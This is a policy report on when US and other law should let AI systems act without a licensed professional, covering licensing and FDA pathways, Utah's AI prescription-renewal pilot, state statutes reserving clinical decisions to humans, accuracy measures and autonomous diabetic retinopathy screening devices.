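# Legal Criteria for Letting AI Systems Act Without a Licensed Professional

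## How the law now controls who may make professional decisions

A professional licence is a government's permission for a person to perform acts that the law forbids to everyone else. In the United States, physicians, nurses and pharmacists all need one, and the acts reserved to licence holders include diagnosing illness and prescribing drugs. Artificial intelligence (AI) software can now do much of the work behind some of those acts, such as questioning a patient, reading the medical record and writing an order that a pharmacy could fill. Legislators therefore face new questions about what evidence the law should require before software may make such decisions with no licensed professional involved, how far that authority should reach, and what should end it.

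A patient with high blood pressure who has taken the same tablet for two years might ask a piece of software to renew the prescription when the refills run out. Even this routine renewal involves a medical decision about whether the tablet still controls the patient's blood pressure and whether a new illness, pregnancy or second medicine has made it dangerous.

### What a licence does

States hold the power to license professionals. The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) represents the state bodies that license physicians. Its *Guide to Medical Regulation in the United States* traces their authority to the Tenth Amendment, under which states make laws for the health, safety and general welfare of their citizens. Every state has a statute, usually called a Medical Practice Act, that defines the practice of medicine and empowers a board to enforce the definition. Volunteer physicians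 and members of the public sit on these boards, and the governor usually appoints them.

A board's first task is to control entry. According to the FSMB's *About Physician Licensure*, every applicant must have a medical degree, complete at least one year of postgraduate training (some states require two or three) and pass a national examination. Boards also ask about the applicant's health, malpractice settlements and criminal record. Physicians in training usually work under a resident permit, which confines them to supervised practice inside their training programme, so the law already grants partial authority to people who are not yet fully qualified. Licensed physicians renew their licences every one or two years, and nearly all states require continuing education. A board infers from schooling, supervised experience and examination results that an applicant will decide well, without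 asking for the applicant's error rate in real cases.

A licence also carries a scope of practice, the set of acts the law allows its holders to perform. Physicians have a very wide scope. State boards license them for medicine in general, not by specialty, so a dermatologist may lawfully renew the blood-pressure prescription. Pharmacists have a much narrower one. Under the pharmacy chapter of the Utah Code, they may advise patients on a drug's value and hazards, provide emergency refills and prescribe self-administered hormonal contraceptives. However, the chapter's definition of "pharmaceutical care" excludes prescribing without the consent of a prescribing practitioner. A Utah pharmacist therefore needs that consent, or a formal collaborative agreement, to issue a new prescription for the blood-pressure tablet, even if the pharmacist knows more about the drug than the physician who first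 chose it.

Discipline comes afterwards, on grounds listed in the Utah Code's *Unlawful and unprofessional conduct*, in the version that took effect on 1 July 2026. These include gross negligence, a pattern of incompetence, and practice beyond the limits of either the licence or the holder's own competence. A separate ground is prescribing without first gathering enough information to establish a diagnosis and identify contraindications (reasons why a treatment would be unsafe for this patient). A physician who renewed the tablet without asking the patient anything could therefore face discipline even if the patient came to no harm. Liability is strict in most civil and administrative proceedings under these rules, meaning the state need not prove intent or carelessness beyond what the rule itself describes.

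Penalties for unlicensed practice help enforce the licensing system. In California, *Business and Professions Code section 2052* sets a fine of up to $10,000 or imprisonment for anyone who diagnoses or prescribes without authority. The Utah Code's *Penalties and administrative actions for unlawful and unprofessional conduct* (2019) made unlicensed medical practice a third degree felony and allowed fines of up to $10,000 for a single violation or $2,000 for each day of a continuing one. The Utah Code's nursing chapter also makes unlicensed practice a third degree felony.

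A program cannot pay a fine or go to prison, so these penalties would have to fall on the people and companies involved with it. Utah's conduct rules are broad enough to reach them, because they apply to any person who issues a prescription without authority from a licence or an exemption, and to anyone who aids in issuing it. The rules also forbid licence holders to let another person use their authority, which could matter to a physician who lets software issue thousands of orders under the physician's name.

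### How the FDA authorises products

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal agency that regulates drugs and medical devices, authorises products rather than licensing physicians. The FDA's *How to Study and Market Your Device* sorts devices into three classes by risk. An elastic bandage is low-risk, while class III covers devices that sustain life, are implanted or present a potentially unreasonable risk of injury. The class largely determines which of three main routes to market a manufacturer must take.

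- **510(k).** The manufacturer shows that the new device is "substantially equivalent" to one already lawfully on the market, known as the predicate; the FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* explains this as being as safe and effective as the predicate. Most class II devices and some class I devices go this way.
- **De Novo.** This route serves new types of device that have no predicate but whose risks the FDA can manage with general rules, or with general rules plus special controls written for that type. Under the FDA's *De Novo Classification Request*, the probable benefits must also outweigh the probable risks.
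- **Premarket approval.** Class III devices need this, the most demanding route, in which the manufacturer must supply valid scientific evidence that the device is safe and effective for its intended use.

When the FDA grants a De Novo request, it creates a new device category, and later manufacturers can use the first device as the predicate for a 510(k). The evidence and controls that the agency accepts for the first device therefore shape what it will ask of later ones.

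The FDA's *PMA Approvals* describes premarket approval as "in effect, a private license" to market a particular device. An FDA authorisation covers one product for its intended use, whereas a physician's licence belongs to a person and covers almost any medical condition. To obtain authorisation, a manufacturer has to provide information about the device itself, often including test results, while a physician provides a degree and an examination pass to obtain a licence.

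### Why one renewal raises both questions

The U.S. Code's *Exemptions and consideration for certain drugs, devices, and biological products* covers drugs that are unsafe to use without the supervision of a "practitioner licensed by law to administer such drug". A pharmacy may dispense these drugs only on such a practitioner's written prescription, on an oral prescription that the pharmacist promptly writes down, or as a refill that the prescriber has authorised.

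The last of these separates a refill from a renewal. If the patient still had two refills left, software could pass the request to the pharmacy because the physician had already made the medical decision. Once the refills run out, somebody has to decide whether to write a new prescription. When a pharmacy dispenses outside these rules, federal law treats the drug as misbranded, so a pharmacist who filled an invalid order from software would also have a legal problem.

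The federal section does not list who counts as "licensed by law", so that depends on state law. In Utah, a practitioner is an "individual" whom the appropriate jurisdiction has licensed, registered or otherwise authorised to prescribe. The Utah Code's definition of prescribing mentions computers only as a way of sending the order, alongside the telephone and the fax machine. The Code's *Utah Medical Practice Act* defines the practice of medicine to include prescribing for any disease "by any means or instrumentality". A company would therefore struggle to argue that a renewal falls outside the act merely because a program produced it. Yet the same definition refers to acts "by an individual", as its drafters assumed that a human being would be using the instrument.

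Permission under federal law does not settle whether state law allows software to prescribe, or the reverse. If the FDA cleared the renewal software as a device, the company could sell it, but in a state that reserves prescribing to individuals, its orders would still not be prescriptions. If a state authorised the software but the FDA had not reviewed it, selling it could break federal law if it met the federal definition of a medical device and needed FDA review. A pharmacist would also have to ask whether a program can be a "practitioner" in the federal sense. The *Healthy Technology Act of 2025*, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives that January, would treat AI as an eligible prescriber where both the state and the FDA had authorised it.

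### Software that advises and software that acts

Much of the difficulty disappears if the software only advises. It might gather the patient's recent blood-pressure readings, check for drug interactions and draft a renewal for a physician to accept, change or refuse. The physician then prescribes under their own licence and answers to the board for the result. Utah already makes this distinction for pharmacists, who may advise on almost any drug but prescribe very few.

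In this report, an autonomous AI system is software whose output takes effect for a person before a licensed professional has reviewed that person's case. Software that renews prescriptions is autonomous if its orders reach the pharmacy before such a review. A physician who audits a sample of renewals at the end of the month may catch a fault in the system, but only after those patients have received their tablets. Software that refers complicated cases to a physician is also autonomous, because it still acts alone on everyone else and decides, without review, which cases are complicated. Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) describes a pilot that combines such referrals with physician review of the first 250 patients.

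A signature can leave it unclear whether a licensed professional or the software made a decision. A physician who approves 300 software-drafted renewals in an hour has 12 seconds for each, which is hardly enough to open the record. The software may have made nearly all of those decisions, even though the physician formally made every one. "Meaningful review" is therefore narrower than approval. It requires a licensed provider to evaluate one specific output for one specific person before that output takes effect, with the power to change or reject it.

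### The parts of a grant of authority

Any law that lets software act alone must specify three things. One is the entry threshold, the standard a system must meet before it may act alone, just as a physician must first have a degree, complete training and pass an examination. For the renewal software, the threshold might be a maximum rate of unsafe renewals in a trial.

The scope limit legally restricts which patients, conditions, drugs or acts the system may handle. A legislature might confine the software to adults who are not pregnant, whose blood pressure is stable and whose drug is on a formulary, the list of drugs that a person or software may prescribe. Scope and threshold depend on each other, because a trial on stable adults taking one kind of tablet is weak evidence about patients outside that group.

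The revocation trigger is an event or measured result that suspends or ends the system's authority. For physicians, board discipline serves this purpose, usually after a complaint and an investigation. Software can be suspended automatically, for example when unsafe renewals pass a set rate, but only if someone tracks them.

### How to measure whether the software is right

Applying a numerical threshold requires a way to tell right decisions from wrong ones. Both software and clinicians can be scored against a reference standard, which is the best available determination of the right answer. For renewals, this standard might be the decision of three physicians who have the full record, fresh laboratory results and plenty of time.

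Sensitivity is the share of people with a condition that a test flags, and specificity is the share of people without it that the test clears. Here the "condition" is any reason not to renew a prescription. Imagine that 1,000 patients each ask for a renewal, and 100 of them have such a reason according to the reference standard. The software flags 90 of those 100, so its sensitivity is 90%. It clears 855 of the other 900, so its specificity is 95%. Ten patients therefore get a renewal they should not have had, and 45 wait for a physician they did not need. A stricter setting would usually mean fewer wrong renewals but more unnecessary waits, so a legislature that sets a requirement for only one of the two measures leaves the other to the manufacturer.

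Concordance is the share of cases in which the software and a reviewing clinician reach the same decision. It is easier to measure because it needs only the clinician's ordinary decision, but a bad system can score well on it. If the reviewer always matches the reference standard, the software in the example has a concordance of 94.5%. A program that renewed every request would score 90%, with a sensitivity of zero. The software and a fallible reviewer can also agree on the same mistake.

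A new method is non-inferior if it is shown to be worse than the old one by no more than a margin fixed in advance. Suppose the software wrongly renews ten of 100 unsafe requests, physicians wrongly renew eight of a separate 100, and the margin is five percentage points. The software fails, even though the observed gap is only two points, because with groups this small the 95% confidence interval (the range of true gaps reasonably compatible with the data) runs up to about ten points. With the same error rates in two groups of 1,000 unsafe requests, the upper end would fall to about 4.5 points and the software would pass. If only one request in ten is unsafe, finding 1,000 unsafe requests takes about 10,000 requests for each group.

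### Four positions on what the law should require

The first position would keep a licensed human in every decision, so that no renewal takes effect without meaningful review. The second would let software act alone in the use for which it was tested, if it met a set standard of accuracy in a proper trial. The third would have the law list in advance the patients, drugs and acts that software may handle, and leave everything else to licensed people. The fourth would grant authority in supervised stages, starting with human review of every case and relaxing that review only as the results justify.

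## The case for requiring a licensed human in every decision

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter asking the state to stop an AI system from renewing prescriptions. Eight of the signers were physicians and three were physician assistants. Doctronic, a telehealth company, had launched the service in January under a regulatory mitigation agreement, a contract in which Utah suspends enforcement of named rules for one company's AI during a limited trial.

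### The Utah board's objection and the state's reply

The signers regarded every renewal as a new medical decision. "Each refill requires reassessment and clinical decision-making," they wrote, using "refill" to include renewals. The prescriber has to adjust the dose, look for side effects and new drug interactions, and check that the medicine still works. Without this assessment, patients may stay on outdated or second-best treatment for months or years.

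The board's members also complained about learning of the state's agreement only after the system was live, even though the board's task is to protect the public. They wanted people with medical backgrounds to review all such proposals before launch, and they recommended suspending the programme immediately "pending further discussion". They did not ask for a permanent ban, and they offered to help the state find safe ways to use AI in medicine.

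The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the heads of Utah's licensing division and its AI policy office replied that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch, and that the software checked patients for side effects, drug interactions and whether their medication was still working. They called the board's role advisory, invited it to examine the pilot's data, and objected that its members had written the letter outside a public meeting. Their main reason for continuing was that a physician was still reviewing every renewal before it went to a pharmacy, so the pilot was "operating safely at the standard of care". The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (August 2026) defines that standard as the skill, knowledge and care that reasonably careful physicians ordinarily exercise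 in similar circumstances.

The officials were thus defending the pilot with the same safeguard that the board's position requires, although the agreement allows later phases to drop it. The pilot was still in its first phase in November, when *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (Tanner, 2026) reported that a licensed practitioner continued to authorise every request.

On the medical question, however, the reply found that the board had explained why someone must reassess the patient before a renewal, but not why software could never do it. The board also did not weigh the harm to patients who run out of medicine because they cannot get an appointment. Tanner describes this problem as particularly likely where clinicians are scarce.

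### Where the medical profession stands

Alan Smith, the family physician who chairs the Utah board, later said that officials had essentially told its members they had no say. He was speaking for himself in an Associated Press story, which ABC News published as *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). The story also reported that five AI specialists, none of them doctors, oversaw the programme. This doesn't contradict the state's account of medical review before launch, but it helps to explain the board's anger.

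Some of the critics in that story would not require a licensed human in every decision. Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania said that Utah had in effect given a medical licence to "something that is not human". But he and other experts did not oppose AI prescribing. They wanted AI to meet standards as rigorous as those for physicians before it could prescribe.

The American Medical Association (AMA) comes closer to requiring a human in every decision. At its annual meeting in June 2026, delegates adopted the principle that AI should be an assistive tool, "not an autonomous decision-maker". They also opposed letting insurers replace physician review with autonomous AI when deciding what to cover. The AMA will seek legislation on autonomous and semi-autonomous tools, including those that prescribe (Henry, 2026, *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts*).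 The legislation would require these tools to work within a physician-led team, at the direction of the treating physician, and to have auditable data showing that they are safe and effective.

"At the direction of" is a looser standard than meaningful review. A physician could direct software to renew a stable patient's blood-pressure tablet for a year without looking at any of the renewals. The delegates also asked the AMA to study the licensing of autonomous AI, so the association has not settled the question.

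The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) has not taken a final position. Its 2024 guidance, Law360 reported, holds the physician responsible even when a hospital supplies the AI, an approach that assumes a physician is making the decision. According to *Federation of State Medical Boards Announces New Workgroup* (2026), a group formed in May will draft recommendations or model guidelines for the boards, focusing particularly on tools that work with little or no direct physician supervision.

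Others want the Federation to act sooner. In a July letter published by the advocacy group Public Citizen (2026), 11 organisations urged it to have state boards oppose AI prescription renewals until further review of their legality and safety. Utah has meanwhile expanded its programme. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reported three more pilots in October, one of them for first prescriptions of acne treatments. In *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program* (2026), the law firm Hooper Lundy & Bookman says similar disputes may arise in Arizona, Delaware and Texas.

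### How statutes write the position down

Several legislatures have put a version of this position into law. The earliest of the four laws compared here is California's Senate Bill 1120 of 2024, which covers insurers' decisions about whether care is medically necessary. The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* and the Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406*, both from 2025, deal with mental health. The broadest is California's Assembly Bill 1979, which the governor signed on 30 September 2026 (final text in GovBuddy's *AB 1979*, 2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Reed Smith's *New California Laws Regulate AI Use in Health Care*.

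| Law | Act reserved | Who may perform it | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1120 (2024) | Denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity | A physician or other licensed professional competent in the clinical issues | Wilful violation by a health plan is a crime |
| Illinois (2025) | Therapy and psychotherapy | Licensed psychologists, counsellors, social workers and similar professionals | Up to $10,000 per violation |
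| Nevada AB 406 (2025) | Mental and behavioural health care | Licensed or certified providers, including psychiatrists | Up to $15,000 per violation for companies; professional discipline for providers |
| California AB 1979 (2026) | Any clinical function that existing law reserves to a licence holder | The holder of that licence | Board jurisdiction over physicians; injunction if the violation is unlicensed practice |

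In Illinois, a therapist may use AI to draft a treatment plan but must review and approve it. The therapist may not let AI make "independent therapeutic decisions", hold therapeutic conversations with clients or detect their emotions, even with approval afterwards. The law's definition of a licensed professional excludes physicians, so these limits on a professional's use of AI do not apply to psychiatrists. Self-help materials are exempt if they do not claim to offer therapy.

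Nevada's law deals more directly with the companies that supply AI. They may not offer a system "specifically programmed" to provide a service that would count as professional mental health care if a natural person provided it. This wording covers AI systems that may fall outside statutes defining a practice as something an individual does. It may not cover a general-purpose chatbot that people use for therapy, since nobody programmed it specifically for that. Licensed providers may use AI for administrative tasks such as scheduling and billing, but not in giving care directly to a patient, even if they check its output.

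Nevada also bars companies from suggesting that their AI is a therapist or a doctor, or that it can provide professional mental health care. California's Assembly Bill 489 of 2025 sets a comparable rule for health care generally, barring AI from implying that a licensed person is giving the care or advice. Licensing boards enforce it, and each prohibited use is a separate violation. The rule protects patients from being misled about who is treating them, but it does not require a human to perform any clinical act.

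California's insurance law focuses on refusals. *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (California Legislature, 2024) allows only a suitably competent licensed professional to "deny or modify" a request for care on grounds of medical necessity. According to DLA Piper (2024), software may not deny, delay or modify care on those grounds, in whole or in part. The bill summary on Plural Policy includes a criminal penalty. The explicit ban on software does not mention approvals, but DLA Piper also described a general rule that only licensed professionals may determine medical necessity, so a health plan that let software approve requests alone would be taking a legal risk.

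The dangerous mistake is usually a wrongful refusal in insurance coverage decisions, but more often a wrongful approval in prescription renewals. A legislature applying California's approach to prescribing might therefore let software refer a patient to a physician on its own but require a human to approve any renewal before it takes effect.

AB 1979 covers far more acts, but it applies only to health facilities, clinics and physicians' offices. They may not use AI to "independently perform" any clinical function that the law reserves for licence holders, or to direct unlicensed staff in performing one. The bill does not cover a company that sells directly to patients unless it also runs one of those settings. But according to the Medical Board of California, existing law already allows only a licensed natural person to practise medicine, so such a company would still be at legal risk if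 its software diagnosed or treated people.

Legislators weakened the bill before passing it. The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (May 2026) describes an earlier version that barred clinical decisions based solely on the software's output and required a licensed professional to exercise independent judgement when reviewing and approving it. The final law requires only "reasonable steps" to ensure that the professional "retains the ability" to exercise such judgement. A physician who approves 300 renewals in an hour arguably retains that ability without using it. The law does not define "independently", so a court or licensing board may have to decide whether a hurried signature is enough.

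The California Nurses Association, a union, sponsored the bill. Its *A.B. 1979* (2026) describes the aim as keeping patient care decisions "in the hands of licensed health care professionals". Hospitals, insurers, technology companies and the state's radiological society opposed the July version or sought amendments, while the medical board stayed neutral.

More states have legislated on therapy than on medicine as a whole. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. These bans are part of a broader increase in health AI legislation. Tanner counted 33 health AI laws signed in 22 states by the end of July 2026. Neither the Illinois and Nevada therapy bans nor AB 1979's ban on independent clinical work contains a test that software could pass to gain an exemption, so a company with excellent trial results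 would have to ask the legislature to change the law.

### Which arguments would survive better software

Supporters of these laws often start with patients whose cases are unusual. Josh Becker, the state senator who wrote SB 1120, said in a statement quoted by the Mountain View Voice that an algorithm "cannot fully understand a patient’s unique medical history or needs". Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, gave Tanner the example of an abnormal laboratory result that might lead a clinician to change or stop a medicine. Software can read that result if it has access to it, but cases are harder when the important fact is missing from the record and nobody has thought to ask about it.

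This argument is about error, so it would fail if software made fewer mistakes than physicians on unusual cases as well as ordinary ones. A lower average error rate would not be enough. In a hypothetical set of 10,000 renewal requests, 500 come from patients with unusual conditions. Physicians decide wrongly in 2% of the ordinary cases and 10% of the unusual ones, making 240 mistakes. Software decides wrongly in 1% of the ordinary cases and 20% of the unusual ones, making 195. The software makes fewer mistakes overall but twice as many for the patients with unusual conditions, whom the argument is meant to protect. Having a human review the software's decisions might not help those patients either. Mia Bonta, who introduced AB 1979, conceded that a human in the loop is no panacea, citing a study in which clinicians' diagnostic accuracy fell from 73% to 62% when a biased model advised them.

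Even very good software will harm someone, so the argument from professional discipline applies whatever the error rate. A physician who could lose a licence over a mistake has a personal reason to be careful. Software has no such reason, but the company that sells it can lose money and market access. Illinois and Nevada already provide for fines on companies, and Utah can cancel Doctronic's pilot. The need for discipline is therefore a good reason to require an enforceable penalty and an agency able to impose it, but it does not show that a human must approve each prescription renewal.

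Accuracy might not be enough to earn patients' trust. "In medicine, trust is not a feature. It is the foundation," John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, wrote in an op-ed on Utah's pilot that Henry quotes. Some patients would refuse software even if it made fewer mistakes than their physician, and the law could protect them by requiring disclosure and a right to see a human. Willing patients could still use the software. To justify a ban for them as well, supporters would need evidence that autonomous decisions damage trust in medicine more widely, and fewer errors might instead increase that trust.

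The strongest case for requiring a human in every decision rests on a duty that one person owes another. In National Nurses United (2026), the labour leader Lorena Gonzalez, supporting a separate California bill on AI and nursing, pointed out that AI tools have no licence and take no oath to "do no harm". If this duty only means that someone must answer for the result, the law could place it on a company or a supervising physician who never sees the individual case, though much would then depend on the liability rules. But patients may also be owed a decision by a person who has considered their case and can be asked to justify the outcome. Neither software, however accurate, nor a physician who signed without opening the record could meet that obligation. A legislature that accepted this reasoning would have to require the review itself, as the earlier draft of AB 1979 did, and accept that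 some patients would wait longer for their medicine.

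## The case for measured performance: autonomous diagnostic devices

A legislature that worries mainly about mistakes could measure them directly instead of requiring a physician's signature. It could let software act alone once a prospective trial shows that the software meets accuracy targets set in advance. In a prospective trial, researchers enrol patients before recording the software's answers, so nobody can pick cases based on those answers.

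The leading precedent is IDx-DR, a program that examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, which is damage to the retina's blood vessels caused by diabetes. In April 2018 the FDA authorised it to report a result without a specialist reading the images, the first such authorisation for a diagnostic AI system in any field of medicine. Early treatment can save a patient's sight, but an FDA official quoted in Retinal Physician's *FDA approves first AI device to detect diabetic retinopathy* (2018) said that about half of people with diabetes do not see an eye doctor every year. The manufacturer, now named Digital Diagnostics, sells the program as LumineticsCore.

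### How the IDx-DR trial worked

*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) enrolled 900 people at ten American primary care practices between January and July 2017. All were at least 22 years old and had diabetes, but none had symptoms or an earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. Partway through, the investigators began recruiting people with high blood sugar so that enough participants would have retinopathy, and they later adjusted the specificity figure for this.

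The practices' own staff took the photographs. Each operator had to confirm that they had never photographed an eye before and then took one four-hour course. The operators took two pictures of each eye with a Topcon NW400 camera and sent them to the software, which first checked the image quality. After three failed attempts, the operator widened the patient's pupils with eye drops and could try three more times. The software then gave one of three outputs: more than mild retinopathy detected, not detected, or insufficient image quality.

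At the same visit, a certified ophthalmic photographer used a different camera to take three-dimensional pictures covering more than twice as much of the retina, and also made a scan that shows swelling. Three experienced readers at the Wisconsin Fundus Photograph Reading Center, which grades eye images for major clinical trials, scored the photographs on a standard severity scale without seeing the software's output. Their majority decision was the reference standard. A participant counted as having "more than mild" disease if either eye reached level 35 on the scale or had swelling near the centre of the retina.

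IDx, as the company was then called, paid for the trial, so the design had to keep the company away from the results. An outside contractor locked the software before the first patient enrolled and barred IDx from it until the data were final. The FDA had advised on the design, the endpoints and the statistical tests. A statute could require the same arrangements for almost any kind of software.

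### What the results established

The reading centre graded 852 participants, and the software gave a result for 819 of them (96.1%). Of these, 198 had more than mild disease, and the software flagged 173. It cleared 556 of the other 621. In the main analysis, sensitivity was 87.2% (95% confidence interval 81.8% to 91.2%) and specificity was 90.7% (88.3% to 92.7%).

Both estimates beat the targets of 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity. The formal statistical test set lower thresholds, and the trial met them by showing that true sensitivity was above 75% and true specificity above 77.5%. It did not show with the same confidence that sensitivity was above 85%, because the interval extends down to 81.8%. A statute requiring "at least 85% sensitivity" would therefore have to say whether the estimate or the lower end of the interval must reach that figure, since IDx-DR would meet only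 the first requirement.

The unreadable images also need a rule. Ten of the 33 people who got no result from the software had the disease. Under the product's label, clinics should retest such patients or refer them to an eye specialist. If all 33 count as referrals, sensitivity becomes 88.0% and specificity 86.3%. Another 40 participants had no complete grading from the reading centre. Abràmoff and colleagues calculated that sensitivity would have been 80.7% even if every missing grading had contradicted the software.

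The software missed 25 people, all below level 43 on the severity scale. It detected all 16 participants with proliferative retinopathy, the most advanced form, in which fragile new blood vessels grow.

An almost identical version of the software had 97% sensitivity on laboratory images. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the lower sensitivity in the clinic partly to the stricter reference standard and partly to pictures taken by novices. They also note that a prospective design leaves less room to select convenient cases. If the law accepted laboratory results, a manufacturer could advertise a 3% miss rate for software that would miss about 13% of cases in a clinic.

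### How clinicians score on the same standard

IDx-DR's trial tested no clinicians, so it could not show whether the software did better than an eye doctor. Abràmoff and colleagues cite three earlier studies in which ophthalmologists examining patients' eyes found 33%, 34% and 73%, respectively, of the cases identified by the same severity scale.

The trial of EyeArt, a competing program made by Eyenuk, allows a closer comparison between doctors and software. At ten of its sites, ophthalmologists also examined the patients, and Lim, Regillo and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*, scored both against the Wisconsin readers. General ophthalmologists identified 35 of 170 diseased eyes (20.6%), while EyeArt flagged 164 of them. Retina specialists identified 22 of 37 (59.5%), while EyeArt flagged 36.

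Eyenuk staff co-wrote the paper. The doctors did much better than EyeArt at clearing healthy eyes. General ophthalmologists wrongly flagged one of 608, while EyeArt wrongly flagged 83. Part of the gap may reflect different thresholds for flagging an eye, since a doctor who saw the damage but graded it as mild was counted as having missed the case.

Even so, if general ophthalmologists like these had supplied the reference standard, most of EyeArt's correct detections would have counted as false alarms. *Evaluation of the degree of agreement in the diagnosis of diabetic retinopathy* (2025) compared EyeArt with ophthalmologists' assessments of 498 patients in the Canary Islands and reported a sensitivity of 100%. That figure does not account for disease that both EyeArt and the ophthalmologists missed.

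A device's measured sensitivity can depend heavily on the grading scale. According to the review *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management of Diabetic Retinopathy*, IDx-DR's sensitivity on one set of Dutch images was 91% under one scale and 68% under another. A law that sets a required sensitivity without naming the scale would let manufacturers choose the one that gives the higher figure.

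### What the FDA allowed

The FDA's decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, limits the authorisation to conditions close to those of the trial. Health care providers may use the software only on adults with diabetes who have never been diagnosed with retinopathy, and only with images from the Topcon NW400 camera. The software reports only on more-than-mild retinopathy, and the label warns clinics not to use it to look for glaucoma or test for diabetes.

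A physician must still buy or order the device, and the label says physicians should review its results and advise patients about referrals. But a primary care physician usually can't check a "not detected" result, because that would require reading the retina, so looking at the result is not meaningful review. The FDA let the software make the diagnostic judgement alone but left treatment to an eye specialist, so the decision is far from a precedent for letting software prescribe.

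The FDA also considered what would happen when the software was wrong. A false alarm sends the patient to an eye specialist, whom people with diabetes should see every year anyway. A missed case is worse, but the agency reasoned that retinopathy progresses slowly and that later screenings would offer more chances to catch it.

IDx-DR came through the De Novo route, so the FDA wrote special controls for later devices of the same type. Manufacturers must test their software under the conditions in which clinics will use it and report confidence intervals. They must also measure how much results vary with the operator and the camera. IDx had tested this by photographing 24 people ten times each, with three operators and two cameras. For 23 of them, all the software's readable results were identical. Other controls require a training programme, evidence that the training works, and a protocol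 identifying software changes that could affect safety.

The controls also require predictive values, which depend on how common the disease is. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the disease. It was 73% in the IDx-DR trial, where almost a quarter of participants had more than mild retinopathy. It would be lower in a population where the disease was less common, even if the software were equally accurate.

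The controls do not set a pass mark for these measures or require a comparison with clinicians. The FDA can therefore accept different targets for different devices, and it has done so.

### EyeArt, AEYE-DS and the devices since

The FDA cleared EyeArt in 2020. *Pivotal Evaluation of an Artificial Intelligence System* (2021) describes the device's trial at 15 primary care and eye care sites. Unlike IDx-DR, EyeArt reports on each eye separately and identifies disease severe enough to threaten sight.

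The FDA cleared AEYE Health's AEYE-DS in November 2022 and again in 2024. Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*, present three company studies, two of which used a handheld camera. They say one picture per eye was enough, but according to the FDA summary in Innolitics' *AEYE-DS*, the first study's figures came from two pictures per eye.

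| Device | People in the main trial | Sensitivity (95% interval) | Specificity (95% interval) | Share given a result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR | 900 | 87.2% (81.8–91.2) | 90.7% (88.3–92.7) | 96.1% of people |
| EyeArt, without eye drops | 942 | 95.5% (92.4–98.5) | 85.0% (82.6–87.4) | 87.4% of eyes; 97.4% with drops if needed |
| AEYE-DS, desktop camera | 531 | 93.0% (83.3–97.2) | 91.4% (88.2–93.7) | 99.1% of people |

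The three devices cannot be ranked from the table because each was tested on different patients. AEYE-DS's sensitivity has a wide confidence interval because only about 57 participants in its study had the disease. AEYE-DS's performance goals were 82% for sensitivity and 87% for specificity. IDx-DR's goal was higher for sensitivity and lower for specificity, so a device with 83% sensitivity and 88% specificity would meet both of AEYE-DS's goals but miss IDx-DR's sensitivity goal. *The diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening in primary care* (2026), a study of screening software in Danish primary care, reports no known universally accepted threshold.

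Changing the camera can undermine the evidence for a diagnostic system's accuracy. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* (2024) describes Digital Diagnostics' 2023 test of a handheld version of its system at eight primary care practices. The new camera took one picture per eye and covered less of the retina. Dvey-Aharon and colleagues, who represent a rival company, put the results at 81% sensitivity and 82% specificity. Limiting an authorisation to a named camera prevents a company from using good results from one camera to justify switching to another that takes worse pictures.

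In May 2026, the FDA's *Total Product Life Cycle* page for retinopathy detection devices still listed clearances for only three companies: AEYE Health, Digital Diagnostics and Eyenuk. The FDA had authorised 1,430 medical AI products by the end of 2025, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*, but autonomy remains unusual among them. Many recent ones pass their findings to a clinician. For example, Innolitics' *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* lists a program that looks for a rare heart disease in electrocardiograms so that a clinician can decide who needs more tests. AuntMinnie's *FDA finalizes easier rules for CADe software* reports that the FDA's definition of one class of software, which marks suspicious areas on medical images, rules out replacing a radiologist's review.

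### Europe and Britain

European certification now extends to autonomous devices outside eye care. In September 2026 the Berlin company Vara announced a certificate for software that can report some mammograms as normal without a radiologist's review (TechRepublic's *AI Can Now Clear Some Mammograms Without a Radiologist’s Review* (2026)). ChestLink does the same for normal chest X-rays, and DERM sorts skin lesions that may be cancerous. The mammogram and X-ray systems' decisions are final only when they find nothing wrong, so a mistake can leave a cancer or a lung disease untreated. For these uses, a legislature should give more weight to sensitivity than to overall accuracy.

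The most useful independent comparison comes from Britain. The English eye screening programme requires its human graders to catch more than 85% of patients who need referral and clear more than 80% of those who do not. Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues (2025), in *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy*, invited 25 suppliers to run their software on about 200,000 past screening visits in north-east London. The suppliers never saw the human grades. Under the proposed use, the software would clear low-risk patients and send everyone else to a human grader.

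Only eight suppliers took part, and Digital Diagnostics was not among them. Excluding ungradable images, sensitivity for disease needing referral ranged from 83.7% to 98.7%, and six of the eight systems exceeded 85%. Of those six, only Remidio's also cleared more than 80% of the patients who did not need referral. This comparison is somewhat harsh, because the systems were meant to flag any retinopathy, including mild disease that does not need referral. Still, they also flagged 4.3% to 61.4% of patients with no visible retinopathy, depending on the system.

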